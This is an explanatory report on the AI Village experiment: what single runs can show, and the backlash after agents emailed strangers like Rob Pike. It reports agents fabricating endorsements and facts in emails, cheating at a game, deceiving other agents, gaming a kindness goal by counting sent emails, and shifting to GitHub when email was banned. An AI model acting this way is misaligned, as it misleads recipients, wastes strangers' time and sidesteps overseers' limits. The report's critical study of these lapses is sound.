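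Even 27 agents are a small sample, because they read each other's messages and copy each other's mistakes, so they are not independent tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's hundreds of thousands of actions all come from one agent with one continuous memory, so they don't show how the model generally behaves, and a fresh copy might never have started writing about sabotage.

Erik Jenner, another donor, was interested in what the Village could teach people about the models' characters. Sage has reported that only the Claude models refused to let a chess program play for them in a tournament, that GPT-5.5 cheated at Wordle, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 deceived other agents more often than any other model, at least in the cases Sage detected. These observations are good reasons to run proper comparisons, but each could depend on the particular goal or on what was already in an agent's memory.

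Sage now describes the project in more scientific terms. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* presents it as a way to find behaviour that standard tests might miss. Releasing the data and paying people to study it also fit Becker's view. But the two purposes can conflict, because an unusual incident makes a good story and a scientist would first want to know how often it happens.

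### What a single run can establish

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) includes the Village in a survey of "open-world evaluations". These are long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers assess mainly by reading a few runs closely. Tekofsky co-wrote the paper, so its inclusion of the Village isn't a fully independent endorsement.

In their own first experiment, the researchers told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with only one avoidable human intervention. That single run is enough to show that the task is possible and to warn Apple that it might soon get large numbers of apps from AI agents. By reading the logs, the researchers also found that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which a pass-or-fail result would have missed. But one success can't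 show how often the agent would succeed if it tried again.

The Village's successes are useful in the same way. For example, the park clean-up shows that agents in early 2026 could recruit strangers for a real event. It doesn't show which model was best at recruiting, because chance differences between runs can be larger than differences between models. Comparing years is also difficult because, between the two fundraisers, Sage changed the models and removed viewers from the chat, the agents chose a different charity, and the public got used to AI agents.

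The Village's failures are harder to learn from. Kapoor and colleagues recommend letting people help an agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they want to test, such as puzzles that websites use to block bots. Sage avoids intervening because it wants to see what the agents do alone. During the park project, agents spent hours failing to set up a Google Form. This shows that they can't yet run such a project smoothly by themselves, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could plan one well if somebody else handled the form.

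Sage already follows some of the paper's other recommendations. Its interventions are visible in the group chat, researchers can get the transcripts, and it has published its approximate costs. It does less well at stating in advance which ability a goal is meant to measure. For example, one goal from October 2025 was "Reduce global poverty as much as you can", and it is hard to say what result would count as doing well.

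The most useful improvement would be to run some goals several times with fresh copies of the same agents, making one deliberate change between groups of runs, such as a different way of condensing memories. At its June 2026 size, the Village cost roughly $2,300 a week to run, so ten one-week runs would have cost about $23,000 plus staff time. The runs wouldn't be perfect repeats, because the internet changes and the agents might find traces of earlier runs, but Sage could start to distinguish a model's usual behaviour from an accident.

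## Why did the AI Village's emails to strangers cause a backlash?

On Christmas Day 2025, an agent in the AI Village emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his life's work, and Pike responded with a furious public post. Much of the anger that followed was about the AI industry in general. But Sage had also let its agents email strangers without anyone checking the messages, a month after reporting that earlier emails were full of made-up claims. Sage told the agents to stop the next day, and in April 2026 it began reviewing their messages to strangers before they were sent.

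### The warning in November

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published on 21 November 2025, described about 300 emails that four Claude models had written to charities and games journalists in two weeks. The post originally said the agents had sent them. Sage later changed this to "attempted to send" because the agents had made up most of the addresses and only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

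The agents sent the emails while pursuing two goals. When Sage asked them to reduce global poverty, they built an online tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits and asked charities to adopt it. Then Sage asked for a popular daily puzzle game, and the agents promoted a copy of the *New York Times* game Connections to journalists and podcast hosts.

Tekofsky compared the emails with what had happened and with the agents' memories and written reasoning, and found that most of the emails contained false claims. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, had turned down the benefits tool in separate replies to two agents. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails until Claude Opus 4.1 was telling people that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus had received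 the other rejection itself, and its memory file contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim.

The puzzle game emails did not start from a misleading message, and most of the agents were accurate at first. After five to ten emails they started inventing users, including teachers and large healthcare organisations, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials to match. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful emails, but GPT-5, which also sent seven, made up endorsements.

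Tekofsky found no case in these emails where an agent wrote that it intended to lie and then did so. Sage later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning across the Village, and Tekofsky reported in February 2026 that it had found 64 cases where an agent said it would fabricate something and then did. That is about one in 1,700 summaries, but the method can't catch an agent that makes things up without saying so first.

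Sage treated the agents' emails mainly as a question of honesty, and the post describes the examples playfully. Sage didn't stop the agents from emailing strangers. The line in the post about telling them not to was added later.

### What happened at Christmas

On 22 December, Binksmith told the ten agents to do as many acts of kindness for a variety of people as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

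The agents mostly chose to send thank-you emails, and they counted the emails they sent instead of the confirmations they received. After clicking "send", an agent would look for Gmail's notice that the email had been sent, then check that its sent folder had grown by one. GPT-5.2 told The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers, that there was no need to reply, which made a confirmation unlikely.

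AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports 157 acts by Christmas Day, though it isn't clear whether that covers one agent or all ten. The page mentions only one confirmed positive response, from someone with a chair-caning business. An AI wrote this account, which contains at least one probable mistake. It dates a complaint from Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, to 18 minutes before the time Claude Opus 4.5 recorded for its email to him.

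There is better evidence for the email to Pike, who co-created the Go programming language and the UTF-8 standard for encoding text. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, downloaded the Village's public records for the day and used an AI coding tool to pick out the relevant entries:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 found one of Pike's contributions to Go on GitHub and added ".patch" to its web address. This shows a contributor's email address even if their profile hides it.
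2. It entered the address in Gmail, but its session ended before it could write anything else.
3. It typed the subject in a second session and six paragraphs of thanks in a third.
4. In a fourth session it sent the email, about six minutes after first reporting that it had found the address. It then began looking for the next person to thank.

Nobody at Sage reviewed the email before it went out. It named the AI Village, linked to the project and warned Pike that conversations with the agent were public by default.

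Pike posted a screenshot on the social network Bluesky with a short, sweary message. He accused the people behind AI of wrecking the planet and society and spending trillions on equipment that can't be recycled, while having their machines thank him for trying to make software simpler. He said he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. He was writing about the industry and didn't mention Sage.

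Other recipients complained directly to the agents. The programmer Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people was not a kindness, and asked the agents to confirm that the whole Village had discussed this. Van Rossum told them to stop.

### Willison's criticism

Willison thought the Village was an interesting test of AI models and expected its agents to make mistakes. He objected that Sage let them send unsolicited email to people outside the experiment without a human reviewing it first. He thought the November post had missed this point by concentrating on the errors. He believed a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

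The email to Pike supports this argument better than the November emails do. It described his career broadly accurately, so a more truthful agent could have sent much the same email and got the same reaction. Willison also thought that thanks from an AI can't feel meaningful. He compared the reaction to the backlash against a Google advertisement in which its Gemini model helped a child write to their hero.

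Willison had a smaller complaint about the signature. The email came from "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", and he had seen several comments from people outraged that Anthropic would email people like this, although Anthropic had nothing to do with running the experiment. Sage could have put its own name first, which would also have told recipients whom to complain to.

Sage's instructions also contributed to the problem because they rewarded volume. Binksmith had asked for as many acts as possible and for confirmation from each recipient, and both are hard to get from strangers without contacting many of them. The agents still chose whom to email, and they ignored the confirmation requirement, which might have shown them that their approach wasn't working.

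### Sage's reply

Binksmith answered Willison on Twitter and made four main points:

- Sage wants to know how well agents do real-world tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. They need to interact with the real world for that, so Sage gives them email accounts.
- The emails had probably wasted very little of people's time.
- Sage should probably have told the agents not to send unsolicited emails sooner, when they started writing to organisations during the poverty goal.
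- It had now done so, both in their prompts and in a message to them, and so far they were complying.

He added that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, so Sage hadn't really grappled with the problem. He also said the reaction was more negative than Sage would have predicted.

Binksmith is probably right about the time, since a thank-you note takes under a minute to read, but that doesn't answer Willison's objection, which was about who decides to interrupt a stranger. The agents had already begun emailing charities about two months earlier, and Sage had published a post about it. In a February review, Tekofsky accepted that Sage could have foreseen the episode and the Village's other lapses, though not how severe each would be.

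Willison at first thought an instruction was a poor solution, since Sage could simply disable the agents' email accounts. He then realised that some instruction was unavoidable, because without one the agents could open a browser and sign up for a free email account elsewhere. The agents might still not follow an instruction, however, and it isn't the human review that Willison had asked for.

On 26 December Binksmith banned the agents from emailing anyone who hadn't contacted them first. This first version of the rule didn't cover contributions to open-source software, and the agents began preparing those instead. That would have taken up the time of the same kind of people as the emails had. Thirty-seven minutes later he also banned comments and proposed code changes on GitHub. The agents then spent the day writing a guide to kindness based on consent, and built a form where people could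 ask for help.

### The public reaction

The story spread quickly among programmers. On the forum Hacker News, the main discussion of Pike's post had 1,237 comments soon after nabla9 (2025) shared Willison's article there in *Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*.

Press coverage was mostly unkind. In Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking compared the $1,984 that the agents had raised for charity with the "astronomical" cost of creating and training the models, plus the cost of running them, and called the sum a modest return. He also mocked Binksmith's claim that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is valuable. The cost comparison isn't very fair, because fundraising was only one of the agents' goals and AI companies would have trained the models whether or not Sage used them. But Sage had introduced the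 project with that fundraiser, so it was natural for a reporter to check it.

It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* was friendlier to the Village, calling it a very interesting project, but sided with Pike. It argued that appreciation from an AI means nothing and wastes time and resources. It then moved on to children watching AI-generated videos and the rising price of computer memory. Like Pike's post, the article was largely about AI companies' effects on people and used Sage's email as an example.

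Some commenters criticized Sage itself. On Hacker News, the user da_grift_shift traced the money from AI Digest through Sage to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name. They compared the emails to a University of Minnesota study in which researchers deliberately submitted bugs to Linux developers who hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. They also called it sleazy that AI Digest's home page displayed a row of logos from its readers' employers. Another user agreed that it was low to spam people and then present that as support.

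That last accusation is mistaken, because the logos are meant to show who reads AI Digest, not who received emails. But it shows how the episode could make people suspicious of Sage's other work.

### Have the 2026 rules worked?

It isn't clear how strictly Sage applied the December ban in early 2026. AI Digest reports that during the park clean-up in February, San Francisco's parks department told the agents it needed three to four weeks' notice. This suggests that an agent had contacted the department first. Sage may have allowed the contact, and a question about a clean-up is a much more reasonable use of a parks department's time than a thank-you note.

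In March, Sage asked the Village's agents to contact AI agents outside the Village. Within half an hour, the Village's agents reported opening more than 20 requests on other agent projects' GitHub pages, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), although some of those requests turned out not to exist. Sage had stopped its agents from commenting on GitHub at all in December, but it had presumably relaxed that rule, since the new goal invited this kind of contact. Even so, people often run such projects and may have to read the messages.

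Since about 14 April, during the second charity fundraiser, Sage has required agents to submit a request for human review before sending unsolicited messages. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* reports that a bug lost all of the first day's requests and that approvals were slow after that. These problems may have reduced donations to the fundraiser, though most of the agents' promotion was aimed at other AIs, which they could contact freely.

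By June the rule also covered posts on websites meant for people. The agent gives Sage the recipient and the text, and Sage approves the message only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith said agents often overestimated how useful their messages would be to people, or didn't consider it at all. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who write first or to message outside AIs.

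This is close to what Willison wanted, and the test is a good one. The email to Pike would almost certainly have failed it. But the system still relies on the agents choosing to ask and obeying Sage if it refuses, since a refusal is only an instruction. AI Village reported that Gemini 3.1 tried to post on Hacker News and LessWrong during the spring fundraiser. It isn't publicly known whether Gemini had permission, or whether the approval system existed yet.

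Sage's approval rule doesn't normally apply when people contact an agent first, and these exchanges can also cause problems. In August, according to floomf2653 in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, users of the prediction site Manifold wrote to Claude Opus 4.5 about a loan that another agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had yet to repay, which led to confusion and a suspicion of impersonation.

There does not seem to have been another public row like the one over Pike. Sage does not appear to have published how many requests it approves or refuses, or how often agents contact people without asking first, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the rule.

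### What it meant for informing people

Sage runs the Village partly to show people what AI agents are like, and in one sense the Christmas emails did this well. The agents found a hidden address and kept going through three interrupted sessions. They checked their work carefully, but against the wrong measure, and they stopped only after complaints and an order from Sage. The episode gave many people who had never heard of AI Digest an accurate picture of what agents could and couldn't do in late 2025. Because Sage publishes the Village's records, Willison was able to work out by the next day what had happened without relying on Sage's account.

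Many of those people probably learned less than this. Press coverage was mostly about an unwanted email and an angry programmer. The episode also annoyed some of the technical readers Sage hoped to attract. Nobody has measured how many, and people who comment on angry threads may not be typical.

Sage could have learned most of the same things without sending the emails. If it had reviewed messages from the start, it would still have seen the agents choose famous programmers, dig up their addresses and count messages instead of confirmations. It would have missed only the recipients' reactions, and it could have asked a few volunteers for those.
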